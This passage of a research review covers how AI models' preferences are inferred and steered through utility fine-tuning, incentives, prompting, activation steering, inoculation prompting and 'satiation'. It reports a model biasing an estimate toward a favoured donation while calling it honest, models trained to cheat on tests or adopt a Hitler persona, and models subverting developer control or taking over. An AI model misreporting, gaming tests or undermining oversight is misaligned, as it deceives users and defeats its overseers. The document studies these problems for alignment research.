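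Only one reported measure tested anything other than a choice between A and B. This was the share of free-form answers that matched the model's highest-utility option, which fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model mostly continued to use its utilities. But the measure compares the model's answers with its own utilities, not with the assembly's wishes, so it cannot show whether any free-form answer changed in the intended direction. Some matching answers may be options that ranked highest both before and after training.

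Unlike a change to an observer's estimate, utility control changes the system itself, because fine-tuning alters the model's weights. But it trains the model on the same kind of question used to measure its preferences. A reckless driver who buys a minivan lowers the predicted risk without driving any better, and a model could similarly learn new answers to the questionnaire without changing what it does elsewhere.

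### Offering models what they prefer

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether inferred utilities affect behavior outside the questionnaire. The study used seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, and fitted separate utilities for outcomes in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals, and enacting policies.

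On average, the utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model and area. Some of this accuracy comes from easy comparisons, since the models almost always preferred saving more members of the same group. But the utilities also predicted 92.1% of choices between policies, where there are no numbers to compare.

Each model then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. For each comparison, the model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and once for one from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece was better, without seeing the promised outcomes.

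Zhou and Ackerman ran three more comparisons to check that the models could do better work and that the judges would notice. One added a plea for maximum effort. Another told the model it was "world-class" at the task instead of "skilled". The last compared a harmful outcome with no outcome, excluding cases where the model refused. The table shows how often the judges preferred the work from the prompt named first, excluding ties.

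| Comparison | Essays | Abstracts | Incident reports | Translations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred one | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort or none | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or none | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

Asking for effort clearly improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while offering a preferred outcome did so in none. The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because more than half of the 8,400 comparisons ended in ties. That left about 138 comparisons with a winner per combination, and a preferred outcome would have had to win around 64% of them to count as a clear improvement. The average win rate for a preferred outcome across all combinations is more informative. Its 95%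 confidence interval, 48.7% to 53.6%, is consistent with a small effect but not with one nearly as large as that of asking for effort.

Zhou and Ackerman tested several other explanations. If the preferred outcomes were not attractive enough, larger gaps in utility should have produced more wins. The tenth of comparisons with the largest gaps had the highest win rate, 57.3%, but the rest showed no reliable trend. Preferred outcomes did no better than the ordinary prompt, which the plea for effort had easily beaten, so the models were not already doing their best. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference. On a coding test, the models solved 57.7% of problems for a preferred outcome, 59.5% for a dispreferred one and 57.3% with none.

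Both the promise and the plea are input interventions. The plea worked much better, even though it required no knowledge of the language model's preferences, while the promise relied on thousands of choices and a well-fitting utility model. The result also undermines the use of policy teaching on such models, because Zhang and Parkes's procedure chooses incentives on the assumption that an agent adds them to its own rewards, and these models did not behave that way.

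### Whether incentives are the right test

The experiment tests only whether a model's preferences affect the quality of its work. A person can prefer one charity to another and still translate equally well for both. Developers train assistants to do good work whoever benefits, and a model that had learned this would produce the same null result even if its preferences affected other decisions. Zhou and Ackerman acknowledge that preferences might affect behavior in settings they did not try, and that they did not test the latest frontier models.

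The models may also not have taken the promise seriously. In *do llms have desires*, an online discussion of the experiment, one commenter points out that it is hard to tell a model that lives depend on an essay while keeping the task realistic. One of the researchers agrees, but replies that models would notice if more explicit prompts hinted at the behavior the experimenters want. The models did worse work when a harmful cause stood to benefit, which is some evidence that they did not simply disbelieve the promise. However, Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the effect could be a weak form of refusal rather than a response to the models' own rankings.

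Other behavior does seem to follow preferences. Zhou and Ackerman report that the closest earlier study, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns. Effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest contrary evidence. In one of its tests, a user asks for an accurate estimate, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentions a bet that commits them to donate to a good cause if the estimate is above a threshold and to a bad one otherwise. A second version of the prompt reverses the rule. The rule has no bearing on the number of spots, but most models gave different estimates in the two versions. In one run where an estimate below 40 million would trigger the good donation,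 Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million spots, then revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million. In its summarized reasoning, it repeatedly called the estimate honest.

This conflicts with the writing experiment less than it might seem to. The estimate alone decides where the donation goes, and a model can change it by adjusting one assumption. A better essay only raises the chance of winning, and writing one takes more than changing a number. The bet also sets good causes against bad ones, while the writing tasks mostly contrasted outcomes that were all good to some degree, such as saving different numbers of people. Finally, Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models, which Zhou and Ackerman did not study as writers.

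Betley and colleagues usually inferred a model's values from the same behavior that the values were supposed to explain, and they acknowledge that this can lead to mistakes. In one experiment that avoids this problem, they asked models how much they liked various leisure activities and then, in separate conversations, asked them to pick randomly between two activities for an undecided user. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked the activities they had said they liked, even when they had a clock they could use to randomize. Preferences measured in one conversation therefore predicted behavior in another where the models were supposed to choose randomly, although the behavior was again a choice between two named options.

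In an exploratory experiment in the same paper, models worked harder to complete a money transfer when they favored the recipient. If this result holds up, Zhou and Ackerman's conclusion applies only to the tasks and outcomes they tested.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, which people report, from *revealed preferences*, which researchers estimate from people's choices. Most studies of language models' preferences ask about outcomes that the model's answer will not bring about. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start the one they chose.

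In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues. The models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, even for outputs of similar length, so a tendency to save words does not fully explain the difference. The difference tended to be larger in more capable models.

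In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The estimated effect was 310 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which means that, other things being equal, a model would choose such a question only about 14% of the time. The models ranked question types similarly, with a typical pairwise correlation of 0.79. Their rankings of tasks from different occupations were less similar, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.6.

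These are consistent dispositions that affect what a model does next, so they matter to anyone who lets an agent pick its own tasks. Wang and colleagues did not compare the quality of the work, so their results don't show whether models work harder on tasks they prefer. The cause of a choice is also uncertain. The researchers note that a preference for a category may be a preference for some feature common in it. The models' favorite category, which the researchers call leisure, consists of questions written to elicit the kind of text that models produce when they can write about anything. Models may choose these questions out of the same habit that produced the text, rather than because they have a goal.

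Wang and colleagues also found that several models had a large position bias, tending to choose either the first option or the second. More capable models chose between questions more consistently, and this trend was less clear but still present when the researchers excluded the most biased models. For occupational tasks, the trend was no longer statistically significant after that exclusion.

### Preferences that depend on the question

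Forcing a model to choose can make a weak preference look definite. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by comparing them in pairs. They then inferred a second ranking from what the models chose in 3,000 moral dilemmas and measured how well the two rankings agreed. In some versions, the models could also answer that they had no preference or that it depended.

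Agreement between the rankings rose when the models could give neutral answers about values in the abstract but had to pick a side in the dilemmas. For Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation increased from about 0.2 to about 0.7, because the model no longer had to express preferences it hardly had. When the models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, agreement fell to around zero or below for many of them. Many models gave neutral answers so often that too few choices remained for a reliable ranking.

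The same models therefore appear to have consistent values or hardly any, depending on which answers the researcher allows. A high score for predicting forced choices, like the 94.4% in Zhou and Ackerman's study, does not measure how often a model would have declined to choose. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied medical diagnosis and found only moderate coherence in models' revealed preferences.

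Mahajan and colleagues also tried to steer models with an inferred ranking by putting each model's own ranking of the 16 values into its system prompt and repeating the dilemmas. A few models followed their stated values more closely, but many followed them less closely, including all the Claude models tested. The researchers cite an earlier study in which a similar method improved agreement by about 23% with three values and 4% with six. A list of priorities may be too vague to settle a dilemma that involves many of them at once.

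Preferences also transfer poorly from questionnaires to games. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, gave three models 15 tests of social and environmental preferences, ten of them established and five newly designed. The models also played three games in which a player's own interest can conflict with a partner's or with the environment. The researchers described preferences in both settings with the same utility function, which, apart from a constant factor, is

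U = m × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff] − q × payoff gap + e × environmental outcome

The weights *m*, *q* and *e* measure how much the model cares about money, equality and the environment, and *a* is the share of its concern for money that goes to the partner. Suppose giving one token to a shared fund returns 0.6 tokens to the player and 0.7 to the partner, so the player loses 0.4 overall. If *a* is 0.5 and the player cares only about money, giving is worth 0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.15, so the player gives. If *a* is 0, giving is worth −0.4, so the player keeps the token.

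In the tests, all three models put about equal weight on themselves and their partner. In the games, *a* was close to zero for every model, and most put less weight on the environment too. The models earned more for themselves than the test results predicted, even in the last round, when they had no later rounds to plan for. An observer who relied on the tests would have expected generous players and calculated an edit based on the wrong preferences.

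Abels and colleagues gave language models 23 personas with different priorities. From choices in one game, they fitted a utility function together with a model of each player's mistakes, such as failing to plan ahead. Without refitting, the fitted utility function and mistake model usually predicted choices in a different game at least as accurately as an ideal planner that knew the persona's intended priorities. But the games shared the same kinds of payoff, and the partners followed simple rules stated in the prompt. The researchers also caution that fitting preferences and mistakes together may not separate them correctly.

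### What a coherent utility shows about causes

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. One can test for this by changing what an action leads to, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the system's action changes. Consistent choices alone do not make a system an agent, since a thermostat also makes consistent choices.

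A prompt can't change a frozen language model's policy, but changing an action's stated consequences in the prompt works as a similar test within a conversation.

Answers to pairwise questions pass a very weak version of this test. When researchers swap the outcomes that "A" and "B" stand for, a model with a clear preference usually switches letters to keep choosing the same outcome. But its answer doesn't bring about either outcome, so a model that only reports which outcome sounds better would answer the same way as one that would act to bring it about.

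When Zhou and Ackerman changed what good work would lead to, the models' work stayed the same, so the models did not behave like agents in those tasks with respect to the outcomes in their rankings. The models did behave like agents with respect to good and bad donations, because their estimates changed when Betley and colleagues reversed the effect of a high estimate. The same model could pass one test and fail the other, so the question is which outcomes affect which of its actions.

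A coherent utility is therefore good evidence that a model's choices follow a stable pattern, and it can predict further choices of the same kind. It does not show that anything inside the model computes the utility, or that the utility affects any other behavior. Suppose one model answers the questionnaire by imitating what a thoughtful person would say, and another uses a ranking that also guides its plans. Both could give the same answers and have the same fitted utilities. Utility control would change both models' answers, but we would have reason to expect only the second model's plans to change.

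To tell them apart, researchers could train a model until two causes switch places in its ranking, then repeat the giraffe bet with one cause on each side of the threshold. If the ranking influences the estimates, their bias should now reverse. This would not prove that the utility itself is responsible, because fine-tuning changes many weights and could alter the estimates in some other way. Changing only the activations that a utility probe reads, without changing the weights, would test that more directly.

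## Changing prompts, observations and surroundings

Zhou and Ackerman improved the models' work by pleading for effort, without needing to know what the models preferred. Most input interventions don't require that knowledge. A policy π gives each action a probability that depends on the input s. An input intervention leaves π alone and replaces s with s′, so the system acts on π(a in s′) instead of π(a in s). Someone who edits a prompt can see the result by running the system on it, without the behavioral model needed to predict the effect of editing an inferred reward.

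One run is weak evidence if the policy is random. A behavior that never appears in 100 runs could still have a true rate as high as about 3%, and it takes about 300 runs without the behavior to lower that limit to 1%. The runs also have to resemble the situations in which people will use the system.

### Instructions, facts, observations and surroundings

The owner of the garden robot could change its input by, for example, instructing it to keep off the flowers. This works only if the robot was trained to follow instructions. The instruction would have no effect on a planner whose only inputs are a map and a reward.

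Giving the robot a fact changes its behavior through its own reasoning. Suppose each step subtracts 1 from a route's value, and the owner reports that the bed is waterlogged and takes four steps to cross. Crossing is then worth 10 − 4 = 6, while going round is still worth 7, so the robot goes round. If the report is false, the robot keeps going round only until it finds out.

The owner could also alter what the robot observes, for instance by drawing a wall on its map where the flowers are. This needs no cooperation from the robot, but it gives the robot a wrong picture of the garden, which may cause mistakes elsewhere.

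Finally, the owner can change the garden itself. A fence around the flowers has the same effect as the flower penalty of 9, so the robot still stays put if a step costs 4. A better change is to shorten the path to a single step and plant a low hedge so that crossing the bed takes two. If a step costs *c*, the path is worth 10 − *c* and the bed 10 − 2*c*, so the path is best for every *c* between 0 and 10. To cover the same range, the reward edit had to raise the goal's reward to 30 and set the penalty at 20. The shorter path also works for the shortsighted robot, which can now see that the path reaches the goal.

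Changing the surroundings can make the desired action best under every reward that the observer cannot rule out, so errors in the inferred reward don't matter. For example, landscaping a garden could keep a robot from walking over the flowers, but the owner has to pay for the work, and the robot will still walk over the flowers in any other garden.

The policy must also respond to whatever has changed. Moving the coin would not redirect the game-playing agent that had learned to run to the end of the level. In Mini and colleagues' mazes, by contrast, moving the cheese redirected the agent better than any edit to its activations.

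### Who controls the input and how long it lasts

Trial runs can show that changing an input causes a change in behavior, but not that the input change is feasible in practice. A company that writes an AI agent's system prompt cannot control the text of the web pages the agent reads. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) point out in *Steer Like the LLM* that prompts are vulnerable to injection attacks, in which such text overrides the intended behavior.

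Prompting's lack of robustness is a greater weakness. In *From Weights to Activations*, a review of methods for adapting language models, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) rated prompting's reliability as mixed because results depend on phrasing and on the order of examples. They rated its reversibility highly, but reversibility is also its main limitation, since removing the instruction removes its effect.

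### Recourse for agents that follow a path

Recourse research has a direct counterpart for agents that make sequences of decisions. *Personalized Path Recourse* (Hong and Wang, 2024) gives the example of an accountant who earns $50,000 and wishes he had taken a path that led to $100,000. He could have studied computer science or trained from childhood as an athlete, but only the first is useful advice if he enjoys mathematics and has no talent for sport.

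Their method starts from a path τ₀ that an agent has taken. It trains a separate policy to find a new path τ that maximizes

R(τ) = goal(τ) + λ₁ × similarity(τ, τ₀) + λ₂ × habit(τ)

The goal term measures the outcome someone wants. The similarity between two paths is 1 / (d + 1), where d is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. The habit term adds up a score for each action, based on how likely the agent is to choose it unprompted. The score is zero when the action is as likely as it would be under random choice. A probability of 0.3 therefore counts against an action when there are two to choose from (−0.51) and slightly in favor of it when there are four (0.13).

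In a simulated city, a taxi driver receives a reward of 80 for reaching the destination, 30 for picking up money on the way, and -1 for any other step. Starting from a poor route, the method recommended the highway to a driver who likes highways and local roads to one who avoids them. An earlier method, which changes at most a fixed number of actions, scored lower on both reward and fit with the driver's habits.

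Hong and Wang also tested the method on Super Mario Bros, starting from a path on which Mario walks into an enemy and dies. They simulated one player who collects coins and another who dodges them, and the method found a path past the enemy for each player. The coin seeker's path had a divergence of 0.318 from the seeker's policy and 1.049 from the dodger's. The dodger's path had a divergence of 0.342 from the dodger's policy and 0.554 from the seeker's.

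This approach avoids the problem that many rewards fit the same behavior, because it uses the agent's policy rather than an inferred reward. It requires a policy that is already known or can be learned from past behavior, and it handles only discrete states.

However, Hong and Wang evaluated the recommended paths, not whether the original agent would follow them. That agent's policy has not changed, so somebody still has to give it directions or rearrange its surroundings. Even if a path fits the agent's habits so well that it would take each of ten steps with probability 0.9, it has only a 35% chance of completing the path unprompted. Running the newly trained policy would produce the path, but that replaces the agent instead of steering it.

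### Prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning compared

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared prompting with activation steering, which adds a direction to the model's activations as it runs. They tested 50 behaviors on the small model Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts simply told the model what to be. GPT-4.1 then scored how strongly the answers showed each behavior, on a scale from 0 to 100.

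| Behavior | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition but cannot supply knowledge. A prompt that names Marie Curie lets the model use the information it has about her, while a steering direction mostly changes its style. Steering was most effective at producing some kinds of misbehavior, and its hallucination score was more than 60 points higher than that of prompting. One possible reason is that developers train models to resist instructions to misbehave, and steering bypasses that training.

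Steering also damaged the answers. Their relevance to the question averaged 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models. Their coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88. These averages cover all trials, including those at strengths where quality fell almost to zero, so they probably overstate the damage at a well-chosen strength.

Bas and Novak describe fine-tuning as a third method but report no scores for it. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested it and 22 other methods on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights. The table gives some results for the smaller model. The first three columns give changes on scales from 0 to 2, measured on English prompts. The last gives how much of the overall improvement, which combines all three scores, remained in four other languages.

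| Method | Gain in target concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| Fixed prompt template | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 98% |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 68% |
| Steering with the difference of two averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |
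| Steering that imitates prompts (A-PSR) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |

Yang and colleagues also averaged eleven side effects, including changes in knowledge, mathematics, bias and resistance to jailbreaks, into one score. On both models, no activation steering method beat the prompt written by a language model at expressing the target concept without causing more side effects on average. The score weights every side effect equally, and some steering methods beat the prompt on individual measures. The table's figures for supervised fine-tuning cover only 13 concepts, compared with 50 for the other methods.

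A-PSR is Heyman and Vandeputte's attempt to close the gap. They treat a prompt as a form of activation steering. Running the same answer through a model with and without the prompt, and subtracting one set of activations from the other, shows what the prompt did at each token. The prompt had a strong effect on some tokens and hardly any on others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same amount everywhere. Their method therefore varies the strength:

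h′ = h + α λ(h) v

Here *v* is the steering direction, α is the overall strength, and λ is a function of the activations *h*, trained to imitate successful prompts. The best versions compared favorably with prompting on two of three benchmarks. In wider tests, Yang and colleagues also found that A-PSR makes the model express the target more strongly than a prompt does, but they found drawbacks too.

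Steering's main advantage is its adjustable strength, which lets an operator push a behavior further than a prompt does. Weak steering also improved some unrelated scores. Prompting had the best balance in these tests and needs no access to the weights. But the prompt was always present, so the tests did not measure its main weakness, which is that the behavior may not last without it. Fine-tuning makes more sense when the behavior has to persist without an instruction, or when users might remove one.

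### Changing the instructions during training

Inoculation prompting is an input intervention that controls what a model learns from training without changing the training data's answers or the reward. Suppose every answer in a dataset is in Spanish and in capital letters, and a developer wants the model to learn only the capitals. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add an instruction such as "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts. When they later leave it out, the model writes in English, in capitals.

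In a paper from Anthropic's fellowship program with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on four flawed datasets. For each dataset, the added instruction asked for the behavior the model was not supposed to learn, or described the flaw in the data.

| Training data | Unwanted lesson | Result of inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Python functions that return only the answer to the visible test | Cheating on tests | With two of four instructions, the model wrote more correct solutions than before training |
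| Restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambiance goes with a high rating | Rating by topic | The best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Math questions in which the user is always right | Agreeing with wrong answers | Most instructions presenting the user as correct reduced agreement, usually with a small loss of accuracy |
| Persuasive but toxic Reddit replies | Harassment | Four of five instructions worked better than a safety instruction added only after training |

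Their explanation is that a model which already misbehaves when asked to has little left to learn from bad examples. In a simple version of this account, the unwanted behavior without the instruction changes by

k × (rate in the training data − rate the original model shows with the instruction)

where k measures how well training under one prompt carries over to another. Suppose that 95% of the training answers cheat, and that the original model cheats 85% of the time when asked and 5% otherwise. If k is 1, inoculated training raises unprompted cheating by 10 points, to 15%. Ordinary training would raise it to 95%.

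The formula implies that the best instruction is the one that most strongly produces the bad behavior beforehand. The correlation between how strongly an instruction did this and how well it worked was 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90 across the four datasets. The rule failed for one model that did not follow instructions. Small changes in wording could also matter. For example, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

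This account would also explain why the goblins spread to answers written without the Nerdy prompt. That prompt specified a personality but not goblins, so the model had to learn the habit in training.

Inoculation can also stop a model from learning a trait the developer wanted. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on answers that were both empathetic and playful, with an instruction to be playful in the training prompts. The model learned neither trait, probably because playful answers tend to be empathetic too.

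### What inoculation leaves behind

Africa and Holmes (2026) report in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* that Anthropic has used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. They tested a version that also mixes in clean examples. After training on solutions that cheat, the model Qwen3.6-27B cheated on 96.3% of new programming problems without inoculation and 4.9% with it. But when a user typed the training instruction or a close variant, the inoculated model cheated 75.6% of the time, compared with 31.5% for the original model. Inoculation had therefore tied much of the cheating to the instruction instead of preventing the model from learning it.

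Other prompts can bring the behavior back by accident. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on data that leads it to adopt the persona of Hitler when a question has a certain format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers to such questions. Inoculation with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this almost to zero in nine of ten training runs. In those nine, restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%, and the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought back some of the behavior. With a different training instruction, the persona returned only under prompts very similar to that instruction.

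In another experiment, training a model on its own answers also helped. The training instruction then produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Reinforcement learning also trains models on their own answers, so inoculation may leave less misaligned behavior there than in most of these experiments. Africa and Holmes cite evidence that inoculation only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

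Their remedy is to replace the English instruction with a new token, teach the model what the token means, and delete it before release so that users can't type it. They trained two Qwen models on reckless advice about extreme sports, one inoculated with the English instruction and the other with the token. When given the English instruction, the first model gave misaligned answers to 32% of unrelated questions and the second to 0.1%. The method failed on sycophancy and harassment. On two other models, attackers with access to the weights could find strings that partly restored the behavior.

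### Giving a model what it wants

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes satisfying some unwanted preferences instead of removing them. It compares them to hunger. Most people would steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable societies give people other ways to eat rather than trying to abolish hunger. If a model wants a high score from its grader, developers could give it one. Even a model that wanted the score to update its weights might be easy to satisfy, as long as it didn't care whether anyone used the updated copy.

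To find the right payment, developers would offer the model a choice on real tasks between a guaranteed payment S and a gamble. The gamble gives a 99% chance of whatever cheap outcome the model wants most and a 1% chance of a neutral outcome, such as no payment. Developers would adjust S until the model is roughly indifferent between the two. From then on, they would pay S, perhaps with a small bonus for good work, unless they catch the model undermining their control.

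Suppose the best cheap outcome is worth 1 to the model and being caught is worth 0, so S is worth 0.99. If the model is 90% sure that the developers will pay, cooperation is worth about 0.89. Subversion is then attractive only if the model thinks its chance of success is above 89%. If cooperation were worth only 0.5, any chance above 50% would be enough.

Satiation supplies what a model is inferred to want, so it depends on that preference causing the misbehavior. Questionnaire rankings may be a poor guide to what to supply, since the models in Zhou and Ackerman's study worked no better for outcomes they had ranked highly. The reward-seeking versions of o3 are more plausible candidates for satiation, because changing their beliefs about the grader changed their behavior.

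A model may also hide or not know what it wants. In the post's two trials of a version of the procedure, Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having such preferences. It reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity in one trial and declined both options in the other. A model might also doubt that developers will keep their promise, especially since they can manipulate its beliefs.

Early readers of the proposal disagreed most about whether a satisfied model would still work hard. Developers could test this and, if its effort dropped, train the model to work hard again, but such training might also make it want more than they can easily provide.

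The most serious objection concerns preferences that developers cannot easily satisfy. If 90% of a model's unwanted motivation is a desire for high scores and 10% is a desire for power, satisfying the desire for scores leaves the desire for power with more influence. Redwood Research notes that the desire for scores would still make the model wary of getting caught. Developers would also see fewer examples of misbehavior to learn from, and might dismiss signs of a dangerous goal as a harmless quirk.

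Redwood Research argues that satiation could keep a model content to stay under its developers' control for longer, but not indefinitely, because models vastly more powerful than humanity would still be likely to take control. It considers the case for satiation strongest for a weaker model that mostly wants to help, but whose desire for high scores makes its safety research careless in ways that people cannot easily check. Rewarding such a model regardless of its score might let it do the research properly, though the post reports no experiment that tests this.

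## Stating costs versus supplying probabilities: a direct comparison

A language model that diagnoses patients can choose badly because it misjudges how likely an illness is, or because it gives the wrong weight to missed diagnoses relative to false alarms. Better information could correct the misjudgment but not the weights, which are part of the model's objective. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, tested one prompt meant to change the weights and another meant to improve the judgment. It inferred each model's weights from its choices, predicted how much each prompt should help, and then tried the prompts.

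### Three options and three costs

In four tasks, the models judged whether a patient had structural heart disease, whether a patient had diabetes or prediabetes, whether a child had a fever, and whether a crying infant had colic. The heart and diabetes tasks use public datasets, and the other two use probability models that clinicians specified. The prompts described each patient in ordinary phrases, such as "is in the 50–64 age group". The study tested GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) had already used the same tasks and models, with 200 patients per task.

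For each patient, the researchers asked a model whether it could make a decision, and what it would decide if it had to. They counted "cannot decide" as deferring, so the model had three options: diagnose illness, diagnose no illness, or defer. In a separate conversation, they asked the model for the probability *p* that the patient had the condition.

A false positive (diagnosing illness in a healthy patient) costs c_FP, a false negative (missing an illness) costs c_FN, and deferring costs c_defer whether or not the patient is ill. The expected costs are therefore

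- diagnose illness: (1 − p) × c_FP
- diagnose no illness: p × c_FN
- defer: c_defer

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.3 to illness and costs of 1 to a false positive, 4 to a false negative and 0.5 to a deferral. The table shows the expected cost of each decision and how these costs change when one of the numbers changes.

| Case | Diagnose illness | Diagnose no illness | Defer | Cheapest option |
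|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 | Defer |
| A false negative costs 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | No illness |
| A deferral costs 1 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 | Illness |
| The probability is 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | No illness |
| The probability is 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 | Illness |

Changing the costs or changing the probability can lead to the same diagnosis, so the researchers needed the reported probabilities as well as the choices to tell which had changed.

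They then looked for the costs that made the recorded choices most probable under a logit model. This is the Boltzmann rule with expected costs in place of returns, so the probability of an option is proportional to exp(−cost / s), where *s* measures how random the choices are. With *s* at 1, the model in the example defers 43% of the time, diagnoses illness 35% and diagnoses no illness 21%. Costs of 10, 40 and 5 with *s* at 10 would give the same percentages, so only the ratios between costs can be inferred from the choices. The researchers set *s* to 1 and reported c_FN / c_FP and c_defer / c_FP.

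The unknown scale would be a problem if someone added a penalty to the model's own costs, as the garden robot's owner did. It matters less here because the prompt gives the model a complete set of costs to use instead.

### Predicting the benefit of each prompt

The cost prompt gave the model the cost of each error and of a deferral. The probability prompt left out costs and stated that the patient's probability of illness "has been estimated to be" a certain value. That value was the true probability, which the researchers had calculated from the data or the clinicians' models.

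Both prompts are input interventions, so the experiment compares targeting the objective with targeting the belief, rather than changing a model's weights with changing its prompt. The cost prompt also uses an edited objective as a guide to what to write. The researchers chose the target costs beforehand and used the inferred costs to predict the result, not to word the prompt.

To make a prediction, they simulated a decision-maker that always picks the cheapest option, given the inferred costs and the reported probabilities. They then repeated the simulation with one component replaced. For the cost prompt, the stated costs took the place of the inferred ones. For the probability prompt, the true probabilities took the place of the reported ones. In both cases, they added up what the decisions would have cost, given which patients were really ill and using the target costs:

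benefit = 100 × (total cost before − total cost after) / total cost before

The same formula gives the actual benefit when applied to the model's decisions with and without the prompt. The table shows how well the predictions correlated with the actual benefits across models, tasks and target costs.

| Prompt | Only the targeted component changes | Using costs fitted after the prompt |
|---|---|---|
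| States the costs to use | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Supplies the true probability | −0.26 | 0.75 |

The middle column contains the genuine forecasts. For the cost prompt, the forecast accounts for about 31% of the variation in actual benefit. That is enough to help choose where to try the prompt first, but not to predict what will happen in a particular case. For the probability prompt, the actual benefit tended to be slightly smaller where the forecast was larger.

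The researchers calculated the figures in the last column by fitting a new set of costs to the decisions each model made after receiving the prompt, so these figures are not forecasts. A correlation of 0.91 means that a single set of costs, combined with the model's original probabilities, describes its decisions under the cost prompt well. The correlation would have been lower if the prompt had made the decisions erratic. Most of the error in the forecast therefore came from models adopting costs other than the ones stated.

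None of these correlations shows which prompt was more useful. A prompt can have a large benefit that nobody predicted, and a correlation can be high even if every prediction is twice the actual benefit.

### How far the models moved toward the stated costs

The researchers measured movement on a logarithmic scale, as a share of the distance from a model's original cost ratio to the stated one. Suppose a model treats a false negative as twice as costly as a false positive, and the prompt states a ratio of 8. If the inferred ratio rises to 4, the model has moved halfway, because the ratio has doubled once and needed to double twice. A ratio of 16 would overshoot by 50%, and a ratio of 1 would move in the wrong direction. The researchers counted 80% to 120% of the distance as on target, which here means a ratio between about 6.1 and 10.6.

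The ratios usually moved the right way, but the models made different errors:

- GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to end up on target. It moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings.
- GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was the most likely to undershoot, and moved in the wrong direction in 25% of settings.
- Llama was the most likely to overshoot.
- DeepSeek was the most likely to move in the wrong direction.

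Wrong-direction moves were more common for the ratio of false negatives to false positives than for the cost of deferring.

An operator could try to correct a consistent undershoot by stating a more extreme ratio than the one they want. They would have to measure the inferred ratio again after each attempt, and this would not help with a model whose inferred ratio sometimes moves in the wrong direction.

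### A probability that also changed the costs

Without a probability in the prompt, some models deferred on almost every patient in some tasks, as if deferring had very little cost. When the prompt included a probability, they made more diagnoses, and the inferred cost of deferring rose. The forecast had assumed this cost would stay the same.

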